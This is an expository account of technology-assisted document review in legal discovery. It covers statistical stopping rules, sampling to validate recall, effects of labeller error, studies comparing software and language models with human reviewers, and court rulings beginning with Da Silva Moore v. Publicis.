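The convention of stopping at the first poor batch did very badly. QuantCI was clearly better than the knee method only at targets of 50% and below, which are of little use in a lawsuit. Even the best rules in the table typically landed 14 points or more above or below the target.

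Later methods require less reading. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule for Technology*, fitted a curve to the falling rate at which relevant documents were found and added a classifier's predictions for the unread documents. On emails from the energy company Enron, with a target recall of 90%, adding the predictions cut the reading from 42.5% of the collection to 8.8%, and average recall was still 97%.

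Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a program called GRLStop on old reviews for which they already knew which documents were responsive. They divided each review's ranked documents into 100 batches. After each batch, the program receives the share of responsive documents in each batch read so far and a classifier's estimate of that share for each unread batch, then stops or continues. In training, it earned the highest reward for stopping in the batch where the review reached its target.

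GRLStop reached a 90% recall target on 94% of the 34 topics in the Jeb Bush emails and required reading about 1% of the collection. On news articles its average recall was 92%, but it reached the target on only 64% of the topics. On Enron it reached the target on one of two topics. A variant that left out the classifier's estimates and favoured recall reached it on both, but required reading 20% of the collection. A party to a lawsuit has only one review, so a good average over many topics gives it limited assurance that its own review will reach the target.

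### A random sample that sets the stopping point

None of these rules gives a party a guarantee that it can show an opponent. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, devised one that does, for CAL and similar reviews. For a target of 80% and a confidence of 95%, it works like this:

1. Before the review, draw random documents from the collection and label them until the sample contains, say, 50 responsive ones. At a prevalence of 1%, that takes about 5,000 documents.
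2. Keep these labels from the review team and the classifier.
3. Calculate how many of the 50 the review must reach. Here the answer is 45.
4. Run the review and count the sample documents as they come up.
5. Stop at the 45th.

The idea behind this comes from the statistics of quantiles. If lawyers carried on to the end of the collection, every responsive document would have a position in the reading order. The position by which they had reached 80% of the responsive documents is the 80% quantile, and the aim is to stop there or later. As long as the review is short of that point, each of the 50 has less than an 80% chance of having come up, so the chance that 45 or more have come up is below 5%. In general, for r responsive documents in the sample and a target of t, the required number is the smallest j for which

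Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of r.

Stopping at the 40th of the 50 sample documents, which is 80% of the sample, would leave true recall below 80% about 58% of the time. Recall in the sample is sometimes higher than true recall and sometimes lower, and a team that checks after every batch and stops the first time the sample shows 80% is likely to stop when it is higher. Lewis and colleagues show this bias with a collection in which every document is responsive and the target is 50%. With a sample of ten, the team stops at the fifth, and true recall is then 45% on average. Under Lewis and colleagues' own rule, the team can check as often as it likes because it chose the number 45 before the review began.

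Repeated elusion tests have the same defect. In a common routine called "accept on zero", the team reviews until it finds few new responsive documents, then samples the unread documents and stops if the sample contains no responsive ones. Otherwise it adds the sample to the training set, resumes the review and tests again later. Suppose 2,000 responsive documents remain among 990,000 unread ones. A random sample of 1,500 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the team draws three such samples and finds few more responsive documents in between, the chance that at least one sample contains none rises to about 14%.

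Two older sample-based rules also have problems. In the countdown method, the team estimates the total number of responsive documents from a sample and stops after finding the target share of that number. If the true total is 10,000 but the sample suggests 7,000, a team aiming for 80% stops at 5,600, a recall of 56%. If the sample suggests 13,000, the team needs 10,400 documents, more than exist, so it never reaches its target. Under Cormack and Grossman's Target rule, lawyers take a sample containing ten responsive documents and stop when the review has found all ten. Lewis and colleagues confirm that this gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 70%. But if one of the ten is an irrelevant document that someone mislabelled, the lawyers may have to read most of the collection to reach it.

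The quantile guarantee depends on correct labels in the sample. It covers whether readers open responsive documents, not whether they recognise them as responsive, so readers' mistakes lower the final recall further.

### Why overshooting costs so much

Any stopping rule looks safer if it stops late, and researchers have often treated extra recall as a bonus. Lewis and colleagues disagree, because the remaining responsive documents are further and further apart in the ranking and each extra point of recall costs more than the last. A small sample makes this worse, since the review must then find nearly all of it. For a target of 80% at 95% confidence, the required numbers are:

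| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the review must reach | Share of the sample | Documents to label at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 5,000 |
| 129 | 111 | 86% | 12,900 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

The researchers tested the rule on nine news topics, drawing 100 samples of each size. On one topic, the worst review using a sample with 14 responsive documents took 14 times as much work as the worst using a sample with 30. On another, the worst review using a sample with 14 took as much work as reading 152,324 documents, nearly the size of the whole collection. Samples with 129 responsive documents kept the worst case lowest there. The smallest sample was best on a topic where only about one document in 400 was responsive, because sampling took a lot of work and the ranking was so good that the review found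 everything within 6,400 documents.

Lewis and colleagues add that a litigant required to produce 80% of its responsive documents may not want to give its opponent 90%. The opponent would not consider the extra documents wasteful.

### Should recall decide when to stop?

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue that a recall estimate should not be the only test of when to stop. They say that researchers devised recall to compare search methods, that nobody can estimate it precisely in a single case, and that even a precise figure would not show whether further reading was worth the expense. For CAL, they advise lawyers to continue until very few of the top-ranked documents are responsive and those few are neither novel nor important. They are right that recall can't show whether more reading is worthwhile. But the producing party decides what counts as novel or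 important and gains by stopping, so a recall target chosen in advance gives it less discretion.

Two papers from 2026 drop the recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) presents two methods that stop the review of medical studies once the evidence shows whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough. Across 135 questions, the methods found 18% to 42% of the relevant studies on average, yet gave the same answer as the full evidence 81% to 97% of the time. That makes sense for a doctor who needs an answer, but a receiving party in a lawsuit is entitled to the documents themselves and wants to draw its own conclusions from them.

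Under the rule in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), review continues only while the chance that the next document matters, multiplied by the value of knowing the truth, exceeds the cost of reading it. This resembles proportionality, but in a lawsuit the producing party pays for the reading and the other side gets most of the benefit. If the producing party also set the value of knowing the truth, it could justify stopping almost at once.

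### Sampling the discard pile

Validation is the sampling done at the end of a review to estimate how much it missed, and the sample has to include discarded documents. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the selected documents alone cannot put any useful limit on the number missed. Two reviews could select the same documents even if one missed nothing and the other missed thousands.

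In the running example, the discard pile holds 990,000 documents, and the review found 8,000 responsive ones, a figure to take as known for now. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of 1,500 from the discard pile and label it. Suppose that 3 are responsive, which is 0.2%.
2. Find the 95% confidence interval for that rate with a binomial calculator. The upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain 3 or fewer responsive documents only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would contain 3 or more only 2.5% of the time.
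3. Multiply both limits by 990,000 to get the number of documents missed.
4. Divide 8,000 by 8,000 plus the number missed.

The next table adds a sample ten times as large, with ten times as many finds.

| | 3 finds in 1,500 | 30 finds in 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of elusion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 95% interval for elusion | 0.041% to 0.58% | 0.135% to 0.285% |
| Documents missed | about 410 to 5,800 | about 1,340 to 2,830 |
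| Recall | about 58% to 95% | about 74% to 86% |

Both samples give a best estimate of 80%, but the smaller one is too imprecise to distinguish a poor review from an excellent one. At 25 documents an hour, labeling the smaller sample takes 60 hours and labeling the larger one takes 600. The larger sample contains 15,000 documents, and lawyers may have read only 20,000 in the review itself.

A sample with no relevant documents is more informative. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, however the auditor chooses the documents, ruling out a given number of misses takes a sample on the order of the pile's size divided by that number. For simple random sampling at 95% confidence, the sample must be about three times that quotient. An auditor who reads 1,500 documents from the pile and finds none relevant can rule out more than about 2,000 misses, which puts recall at 80% or higher. To show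 95% recall, the auditor would have to read about 7,000 without finding a relevant one. The party must also settle its selection and the test before anyone sees the labels. If it changes the cut-off after a bad result, it needs a new sample.

Many lawyers believe that a sample of about 2,400 documents will measure anything to within 2%. Grossman and Cormack attribute this to confusion about what the 2% refers to. Such a sample estimates a share of the whole collection to within two percentage points. In a collection of a million documents, that margin is 20,000 documents, twice the number of responsive documents in the example. Yang and colleagues calculate that to estimate recall itself to within five points, a simple random sample must contain about 385 responsive documents. At 1% prevalence, that means labelling about 38,500 documents.

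The number found is also an estimate. The producing party knows that its lawyers selected 10,000 documents, but not that 2,000 of these are false positives. If it counted all 10,000 as correct and estimated 2,000 misses, it would report a recall of 83%. Grossman and Cormack therefore sample every pile separately, including the documents that lawyers read and rejected. With the earlier assumption that 1,500 of the 2,000 missed documents were among those, their method might give these results:

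| Pile | Size | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 10,000 | 400 | 320 | 8,000 |
| Read and rejected | 10,000 | 400 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Never read | 980,000 | 1,600 | 1 | about 610 |

Estimated recall is 8,000 out of about 10,110, or 79%. It would have been 84% if the last sample had contained no responsive documents, and 75% if it had contained two. The middle row shows that most of the loss came from the lawyers' own judgments.

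### What the denominator leaves out

Responsive documents lost to search terms before the review also count as missed. If the terms kept 75% of them, the 10,000 in the million are what remains of an original 13,333, and the review found 8,000:

- Reported recall: 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%
- True recall: 8,000 / 13,333 = 60%

No sample from the million documents, however large, could reveal the difference, because the other 3,333 responsive documents are not among them. The party has to keep the culled documents and sample them too. Grossman and Cormack suggest sampling another 1,600 documents for this. If the search terms had removed two million documents, a sample of that size would contain two or three responsive ones on average. Even if it contained none, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 4,600 missed documents. The sample is therefore large enough to expose disastrous search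 terms, but too small to measure how many documents mediocre ones missed. Grossman and Cormack also assume that the party collected the right files, so documents on a phone that nobody copied would not affect any of the estimates.

### Mistakes in labelling the sample

All these calculations assume that the person labelling the sample is right. In the sample of 15,000, 30 documents are responsive and 14,970 are not, so different mistakes have very different effects:

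| Labeller's mistakes | Finds | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,980 | 80% |
| Overlooks 30% of the responsive documents | 21 | 1,386 | 85% |
| Wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 of the others responsive | 45 | 2,970 | 73% |
| Wrongly marks 1 in 100 of the others responsive | 180 | 11,880 | 40% |

A labeller who is wrong about just 1% of the non-responsive documents makes a decent review look poor. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of errors grows with it, and the confidence interval doesn't account for them. A second reader should check every document the labeller marked responsive and some of those marked non-responsive, without knowing which are which. Checking only the documents marked responsive can only raise the estimate of recall.

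Even good reviewers will disagree about some documents. Grossman and Cormack cite studies in which one competent team agreed with no more than about 70% of the documents that another had called responsive. They therefore consider an estimated recall of 70% to 80%, measured by an independent expert, consistent with a good review, though not proof of one. A higher figure may only mean that the reviewers graded their own work. If the lawyers who ran the review misunderstood the request and labelled the sample the same way, their mistakes would count as correct. The majority vote of three experts would be a better standard than one expert's opinion, but parties rarely pay for it.

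The labeller also shouldn't know which pile a document came from. Grossman and Cormack compare the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could answer only when the questioner knew the answer. A lawyer who knows that colleagues have already rejected a document may be inclined to agree with them, and in a validation sample every such agreement raises the reported recall. Grossman and Cormack cite six studies to show that such knowledge sways people whatever their motives, and that even the order of the documents can influence them.

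A sample drawn only from the discard pile can't be blind, because the labeller will soon work out where it came from. Grossman and Cormack's procedure mixes the samples from all the piles, shuffles them and hides the earlier labels and the software's scores. The labeller should be a lawyer who knows the case and the requests, though not necessarily a senior one. Once the labels are final, the parties should both count and read the responsive documents that the review missed, because a review can do well on average and still miss an entire subject.

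## How machine-assisted review compares with lawyers reading everything

Many lawyers used to see TAR as a cheap but inferior substitute for reading every document. Grossman and Cormack list three common assumptions behind that view: that a legal request defines relevance more precisely than an ordinary search does, that lawyers judge relevance better than other people, and that a production is easiest to defend if a lawyer has examined each document. The third is a legal question, but researchers can test the first two. To do so, they need an answer key, a set of labels that counts as correct. Much of the argument over their results concerns who made that key and how.

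### What searchers miss and how far experts agree

In Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment, searchers using keywords believed they had found at least 75% of the responsive documents when they had found 20% on average. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so they couldn't tell from the results that they had missed so many. The experiment shows how badly searchers judge what they haven't seen, but it doesn't measure how well people identify responsive documents by reading them.

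Blair and Maron argued that the searchers couldn't have done better even if they had known how much was missing. The computer scientist Gerard Salton replied that they could have, by broadening their queries or using the system's relevance ranking and accepting more irrelevant documents. Salton may well have been right about the software, but searchers who think they have finished have no reason to broaden a query. Grossman and Cormack also cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, while their average recall was 7%.

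Reading every document doesn't settle which ones are relevant, because readers disagree. Ellen Voorhees, a researcher at the US standards institute that runs TREC, compared three sets of relevance labels for the same 13,435 documents on 49 topics. The labellers were professionals, most of them former intelligence analysts. Voorhees measured overlap, which is the number of documents both readers call relevant divided by the number at least one of them calls relevant. If one reader picks documents W, X, Y and Z and another picks V, W and X, they share two out of five, an overlap of 40%. The three pairs of label sets overlapped by 42%, 43% and 49%.

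Overlap limits the score that anyone can get. If one reader's labels become the answer key, the other reader's F1 follows from a formula that Oard and Webber give:

F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

An overlap of 49% gives an F1 of 66%, so an expert who read every document could score only 66% against a colleague's labels. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for search systems, because people agree with each other no better than that.

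### A merger review done again

In a 2010 study, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot looked for the same problem in a real legal review. When Verizon bought MCI, the US Department of Justice made a second request for information, and 225 lawyers reviewed the companies' documents at a cost of more than $13 million. For the study, two new teams of professional reviewers independently labelled a random sample of 5,000 of these documents. The two teams' selections overlapped by 28%, and each team's selections overlapped with the original production by about 16%.

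The two new teams disagreed on 1,487 documents. Oot, a senior litigator at Verizon, decided which team was right about each one. Grossman and Cormack combined his decisions with the labels on which the teams agreed to make an answer key. They compared the resulting scores with those the teams got when the original production was the key. Two vendors had also labelled the documents with TAR software.

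| Review | Recall, Oot's key | Precision, Oot's key | Recall, original production as key | Precision, original production as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 77% | 61% | 49% | 20% |
| Human team B | 84% | 56% | 53% | 18% |
| Software C | – | – | 46% | 27% |
| Software D | – | – | 53% | 30% |

Team A's recall was 77% and its precision 61% when scored against Oot's key, but the same labels scored 49% and 20% against the original production. These percentages imply that Oot's key contained about twice as many responsive documents as the original production did. The key also raised the human teams' scores because it treated every label they shared as correct, so a responsive document that both teams had missed didn't count as a miss.

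The software can't be scored against Oot's key because one of the vendors had used some of his decisions to train its system. Against the original production, the software had about the same recall as the human teams and 7 to 12 points higher precision. That advantage is small compared with the 40-point difference that the choice of key made to team A's precision. Oard and Webber think the study supports only the conclusion that the software agreed with the human reviewers no worse than the reviewers agreed with each other.

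Of the two human teams, team B had the higher recall and team A the higher precision under both keys. An imperfect key can therefore still show which of two reviews found more of the relevant documents, even when the percentages are unreliable.

### The 2009 TREC comparison

The study that lawyers cite most often in favour of TAR is Grossman and Cormack's article of 2011, on which the first judge to approve TAR relied. It reuses data from an exercise at TREC in 2009, which worked like this:

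1. The organizers gave eleven teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, an invented complaint against the company and seven requests for documents. No team took on more than four requests.
2. For each request, a senior lawyer called the topic authority answered the teams' questions and wrote guidelines on what counted as responsive.
3. The teams searched the collection with any mix of software and human effort, and submitted their selections.
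4. Volunteer reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. They were mainly law students for some requests and lawyers from professional review companies for others.
5. The teams saw these labels and could appeal against them. The topic authority decided the appeals, and every label that nobody had appealed stood.

The organizers used the labels from step 5 as an answer key to score the teams. Grossman and Cormack realized that they could use the same key to score the reviewers from step 4. They estimated what recall and precision those reviewers would have had if they had labelled the whole collection.

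The TAR results came from two teams' entries. H5, a San Francisco search company, wrote large numbers of narrow queries that each caught a few documents, nearly all of them relevant. It refined the queries by reviewing 20,000 documents over seven or eight weeks, but declined to say how many hours that took. The University of Waterloo team started with ordinary searches, then used a classifier built to catch spam. One person read the top-ranked documents at about three seconds each. The team spent 118 hours on its four requests.

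| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall, TAR | Recall, manual | Precision, TAR | Precision, manual | Documents read for TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201: "prepay" deals | Law students | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% | 6,145 (0.7%) |
| 202: deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 12,646 (1.5%) |
| 203: financial forecasts | Professionals | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% | 4,369 (0.5%) |
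| 204: destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% | 20,000 (2.4%) |
| 207: football and gambling | Professionals | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% | 34,446 (4.1%) |
| Average | | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% | 15,521 (1.9%) |

H5 handled request 204 and Waterloo handled the other four. TAR had much higher precision on every request except the one about football, and those differences are too large to be due to chance. TAR's recall was clearly higher on requests 203 and 204, but the differences on the other three requests and the 17-point difference between the averages could be due to chance. Grossman and Cormack therefore claim only that TAR's recall was at least as high, with about one fiftieth of the reading.

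A modest error rate is enough to produce precision as low as the students' 5% on request 201. About 2,500 documents were responsive to that request. If the students wrongly accepted about 4% of the other 834,000, they would have selected some 36,000 irrelevant documents along with the 1,900 responsive ones they found. Anyone who reads a huge collection in which almost everything is irrelevant faces this problem. TAR largely avoids it because people never see most of the irrelevant documents.

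Grossman and Cormack also checked whether the professionals had missed only borderline documents. They examined 211 documents from requests 204 and 207 that the professionals had rejected but the TAR team and the topic authority considered responsive. They judged that 65% were plain mistakes, 31% came from misreading the guidelines and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer looking for documents about shredding had rejected an email whose writer expected to be shredding until 11 a.m. Another had rejected a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues, although the request named fantasy football. The misreadings were easier to excuse. For example, one reviewer had passed over an automatic warning that asked the owner of a full mailbox to delete messages.

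### Objections to the 2009 comparison

The article's title says that TAR "can be" more effective than reading everything, which one properly measured example is enough to prove. Its conclusion makes the stronger claim that TAR "can (and does) yield more accurate results". A litigant needs to know whether its own TAR review would be better than its own reviewers' work, and results from five requests handled by two strong teams can't show that.

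Grossman and Cormack chose those two teams out of eleven because they expected them to do best, and they already knew that the teams' entries had the top scores on all five requests. To compensate, they made their test of statistical significance eleven times stricter, and the main results were still significant. This rules out a lucky pick, but it doesn't show that the two teams were typical. Oard and Webber report that the software company Equivio also attempted the football request and had an F1 of 51%, compared with the professional reviewers' 84%. In 2010 Waterloo's F1 scores on three new requests were only 4%, 28% and 23%, with a different person doing the reading and marking far fewer documents as relevant.

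Critics also said that the manual reviewers were unskilled, poorly trained or poorly supervised. They were volunteers, and a law firm with a client's case at stake would normally answer reviewers' questions, check samples of their work and replace the weakest reviewers. On request 203, one team that used keyword searches had an F1 of 29%, against 17% for the professional reviewers, so the manual review was a weak comparison for TAR on that request.

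Better-qualified readers might not have helped much, though. In one experiment that Oard and Webber describe, law students and library science students labelled TREC documents with about the same speed and agreement, although the law students believed that their legal training mattered. In another, two high-school students relabelled documents from request 204 more reliably than TREC's original reviewers had. Giving them the topic authority's detailed guidelines did not make them agree more. These results suggest that conditions and motivation matter more than a law degree, but they also confirm that TREC's reviewers were easy to outperform.

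Grossman and Cormack reply that the exercise favoured the manual reviewers in other ways. The sample they read had a higher proportion of responsive documents than the full collection, so their work was less tedious than reading all 836,165 documents. For request 202, the reviewers' guidelines named the relevant deals and companies, which the teams had to discover for themselves.

The answer key is a harder problem, because the teams could appeal against its labels and the manual reviewers could not. In 2009 the topic authority read the teams' reasons for thinking a label was wrong, and the teams won 78% of their appeals. In 2010 the organizers withheld the teams' arguments, and the success rate dropped to 38%. Oard and Webber suggest that, after reading the arguments, the topic authority may have noticed something they had overlooked or changed their idea of what was relevant. When Grossman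 and Cormack later reread a sample of the successful appeals, they judged about 5% of the topic authorities' decisions to be clearly wrong.

On four requests, the appeals raised the best entries' estimated recall from less than 20% to about 80%. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), argue that such a rise can happen without favouritism. TREC's sample represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents per request, so wrongly accepting a few in every thousand as relevant was enough to make a good search look poor. The appeals removed most of those mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but the teams' final scores still came from an answer key that they had helped to correct. That also helps to explain how they could exceed Voorhees's upper bound, which applies to readers who work independently.

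Finally, the authors had a stake in the result. Cormack belonged to the Waterloo team, and both authors helped coordinate TREC's legal exercises. An H5 employee had designed the exercise, though Oard and Webber say the company's team kept at arm's length from it. They also say that Webber's 2011 re-analysis of the data generally confirmed the findings.

### The archivist who read 400,000 emails

Cormack and Grossman's 2017 paper tried to answer the critics with two experiments that had no appeals, no topic authority and no skilled search team. In one, they simulated reviews of the 567,528 documents from which Voorhees had taken her sample. The labels of one of her experts served as the answer key, and a second expert's labels stood in for the person doing the review. The software was CAL, with the knee method to decide when to stop. These are the averages over 98 simulated reviews:

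| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| CAL, counting every document it shows to the expert | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| CAL, counting only documents the expert accepts | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| The same, with another expert settling conflicts | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

Continuous active learning (CAL) showed the expert 94% of the documents that the answer key listed as relevant, but the expert marked only a little over half of those as relevant. Most of the missed documents were therefore missed because the reviewing expert disagreed with the expert who had made the key.

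The last row is the best result, and Cormack and Grossman emphasize it. There, a second expert checked documents that the software ranked highly but the reviewer had rejected, and low-ranked documents that the reviewer had accepted. The manual review had no second reader, so the fair comparison is with CAL and a single reader. CAL had about the same recall as the manual review and 12 points better precision, with 4% of the reading. The last row shows that software can direct a second reader's time, since checking about 750 extra documents per review raised recall by 9 points.

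The other experiment used emails from the administration of Tim Kaine, a former governor of Virginia. Roger Christman, the state's senior records archivist, had read all 401,960 of them as part of his job. At least two years later, he relabelled a sample of 2,798 without seeing his earlier decisions. A couple of months after that, he reviewed the 901 documents he had labelled differently the second time. The final answer key used his first two labels where they agreed and his third where they didn't. The table compares his original reading with a simulated CAL review in which his second reading settled conflicts between his first reading and the software.

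| Task | Recall, Christman alone | Recall, with CAL | Precision, Christman alone | Precision, with CAL | Emails read alone | Emails read with CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails about the Virginia Tech shooting, under a legal hold | 97% | 96% | 91% | 96% | 401,960 | 40,522 |
| Emails worth archiving | 89% | 90% | 84% | 89% | 381,819 | 332,410 |
| Archived emails with restricted access | 98% | 95% | 75% | 80% | 146,594 | 38,048 |

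CAL saved 90% of the reading on the legal hold but only 13% on the archival task, where Christman had marked 38% of the emails as worth keeping. The scores are much higher than in the other studies because Christman supplied both the labels and the answer key. They show that software can save a conscientious expert a great deal of reading without making the result worse, but not that another archivist would have agreed with him.

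The software in all of these studies is now outdated. They tested classifiers and hand-written queries, mostly with people reading every document before handing it over. A language model can label documents on its own, which changes what a comparison has to measure.

### Language models against human reviewers

Much of the recent evidence comes from companies that sell language-model review or law firms that use it. Redgrave's study of the opioid documents is the most useful because university researchers have had access to its data. The contract lawyers it compared with Relativity's aiR eventually labelled the whole collection, so the data also include a conventional review in which people read everything.

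Cormack and Grossman report that the contract lawyers read everything but found only 48 of the 73 sampled documents that the expert called responsive, a recall of 66%. They rejected the other 25. Reading the last 10,595 documents in the collection added just one of the 48. The language model found 64 of the 73. The 95% confidence intervals for recall, 52% to 75% for the lawyers' active-learning review and 78% to 94% for the model, don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

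The language model's advantage in recall came with lower precision. Overlap with the expert's labels takes both kinds of mistake into account, and it gives a less clear result:

| Labels compared with the expert's | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Language model, strict setting | 42% |
| S-CAL classifier, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels | 36% |
| Contract lawyers | 32% |
| Language model, liberal setting | 28% |

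The liberal setting achieved the 88% recall, but it agreed with the expert slightly less than the lawyers did. The strict setting agreed with him more, though the sample is too small to conclude much from differences this size. The classifier also agreed with the expert more than the people who had trained it did, probably because it learned their general standard and not their scattered mistakes.

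The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers had selected, which suggests that he and they understood the request differently. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the language model and the manual review were comparable, but point out that the model may have scored well because the lawyer who wrote its instructions happened to see the case as the expert did. With only one team of lawyers, one author of instructions and one expert, the study can't separate the effect of that agreement from the quality of the technology. Cormack and Grossman also note that the opioid litigation has been widely publicized, so the result may not apply to an obscure dispute. The same objection applies to the Enron emails.

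In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, Cameron questions the expert's reliability. The expert changed ten of his calls after seeing the language model's reasons. If those changes were right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, even though his calls were treated as the correct answers. If they were wrong, the model's reasons had led him to make ten mistakes. Redgrave had no second expert to determine which. Cameron also points out that the contract team's own quality check put the team's recall at 100%, while the expert's sample put it at 64%. The check could not detect responsive documents that the lawyers had read and wrongly rejected.

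Relativity, the maker of aiR, distributes Redgrave's paper and calls the study independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. In *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), Cimplifi, an e-discovery company that supported the work, describes itself as a neutral participant. These connections don't make the numbers wrong, and Redgrave deserves credit for sharing data that let critics challenge its headline.

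Keeling and colleagues tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a real matter. A pre-publication version of their article reported a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%, and the published version lowered the recall to 84%. These results are harder to interpret because the human reviewers' labels were the answer key. Such a test can't show that a language model is more accurate than people, because it counts every disagreement with them as the model's error, even when the model is right.

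*GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data*, published by Everlaw, which sells a competing product, reports a recall of 89% and a precision of 67% over four sets of documents. It compares these figures with a human range of 25% to 80% for recall and 5% to 89% for precision. That range comes from the TREC volunteers of 2009, who reviewed different documents for different requests. On one of the four sets, Everlaw compared the model directly with first-level reviewers, treating a second round of human review as the correct answers. The model had a recall of 82%, which the company describes as 36% better than the reviewers'.

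Language models also did well at checking legal invoices, a related task. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) tested them against lawyers and billing specialists, and the best models had an F-score of 81% on individual lines of a bill, compared with 43% for the best group of people. Billing rules probably leave less room for interpretation than a request for documents, so lawyers may learn little about document review from the size of that gap.

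### What "better than people" can mean

Oard and Webber collected six studies of agreement between readers and found that when one reader's labels are used as the answer key, another reader's F1 is typically around 50%. F1 varies more with the topic than with the pair of readers. In the 2009 exercise, professional reviewers had an F1 of 84% on football and 17% on financial forecasts. A vendor's score therefore means little without a human score on the same request, measured with the same key. An unusually high score may mean that the request was easy, or that whoever made the key had already seen the software's answers.

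The least demanding claim for software is that it disagrees with lawyers no more than lawyers disagree with each other. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot found roughly this, and it is a reasonable argument for allowing software wherever courts already accept human review. But two reviews can agree equally well with a third and still make errors with different consequences. Tired people tend to miss scattered documents, while a classifier or a badly worded instruction may miss every document of a certain kind.

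A more ambitious claim is that software matches the decisions of the lawyer in charge more closely than hired reviewers do. That fits the lawyer's legal duty to certify the response. In its strict setting, Redgrave's language model had a 42% overlap with the lawyer's decisions, against 32% for hired reviewers. However, the lawyer in charge works for the producing party. If that lawyer reads the request too narrowly, software that matches the lawyer's decisions will leave out the same documents every time, and its measured recall will still be high.

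The claim that would matter most to a receiving party is that software makes fewer mistakes that no reasonable lawyer would defend, such as marking an email about shredding as irrelevant. That claim also depends least on whose idea of relevance is correct. Grossman and Cormack came closest to testing it in 2011, but they sorted the mistakes themselves and looked only at those made by people. A fairer test would mix together the responsive documents that each method missed and ask lawyers from both sides of a dispute which omissions they could justify, without telling them whether a person or a machine had missed each one.

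## What courts have accepted, ordered and refused since 2012

Courts decide whether lawyers may certify a production when nobody has read most of the collection. In the United States, the question usually goes to a magistrate judge, who handles discovery disputes for the district judge in charge of the case. These rulings seldom reach an appeals court and don't bind other courts, so the law on TAR consists largely of examples that other judges may follow or ignore.

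### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis

Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, argued for predictive coding in a trade magazine in October 2011. Four months later, Peck (2012) became the first judge to approve it, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. The people whose files both sides agreed to search had about three million emails. Both sides accepted predictive coding but disagreed about how MSL should use it, and Peck added a footnote to correct blogs that had reported he was forcing it on the parties.

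MSL first proposed to train the software and then review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000, or $5 each. At that price, reviewing all three million documents would have cost $15 million. Peck called the proposal a "pig in a poke". Until the software had ranked the documents, nobody could know how many important ones would fall below the top 40,000.

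Under the protocol he approved, the review had five steps:

1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 emails.
2. They complete the seed set with documents they choose themselves and the top 50 results of various keyword searches. They also label about 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords.
3. The software trains on the seed set, and the lawyers correct it over seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each.
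4. They check a random sample of 2,399 documents from the discard pile.
5. They read the documents that the software predicts to be relevant and produce those that are.

MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document that its lawyers labelled in the first four steps, including the irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs could challenge any label, but had to return the irrelevant documents afterwards. This was a large concession, because a party normally has no right to see irrelevant documents. Peck had told MSL at the first conference that it would have to share the seed set, so that the plaintiffs could object if MSL's lawyers were training the software badly.

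The plaintiffs still objected that the protocol excused MSL's lawyers from certifying that the production was complete. Peck replied that the rules require completeness only for the initial disclosures, in which each side lists the evidence it may use. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify a complete search of three million emails by any method. The plaintiffs also wanted the software to pass the reliability test for expert evidence. Peck held that this test governs what a jury may hear, and that an email's admissibility depends on the email itself, not on how the lawyers found it.

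The plaintiffs had a better point about the last sample, since the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents it could contain. Peck thought it too early to set one, because a single "smoking gun" might justify retraining the software while several repetitive documents might not matter. His reasoning was sensible, but it left the plaintiffs without a standard to hold MSL to. The sample was also too small to offer much reassurance. Even if it had contained no relevant documents, as many as 3,700 could have remained in a discard pile of three million.

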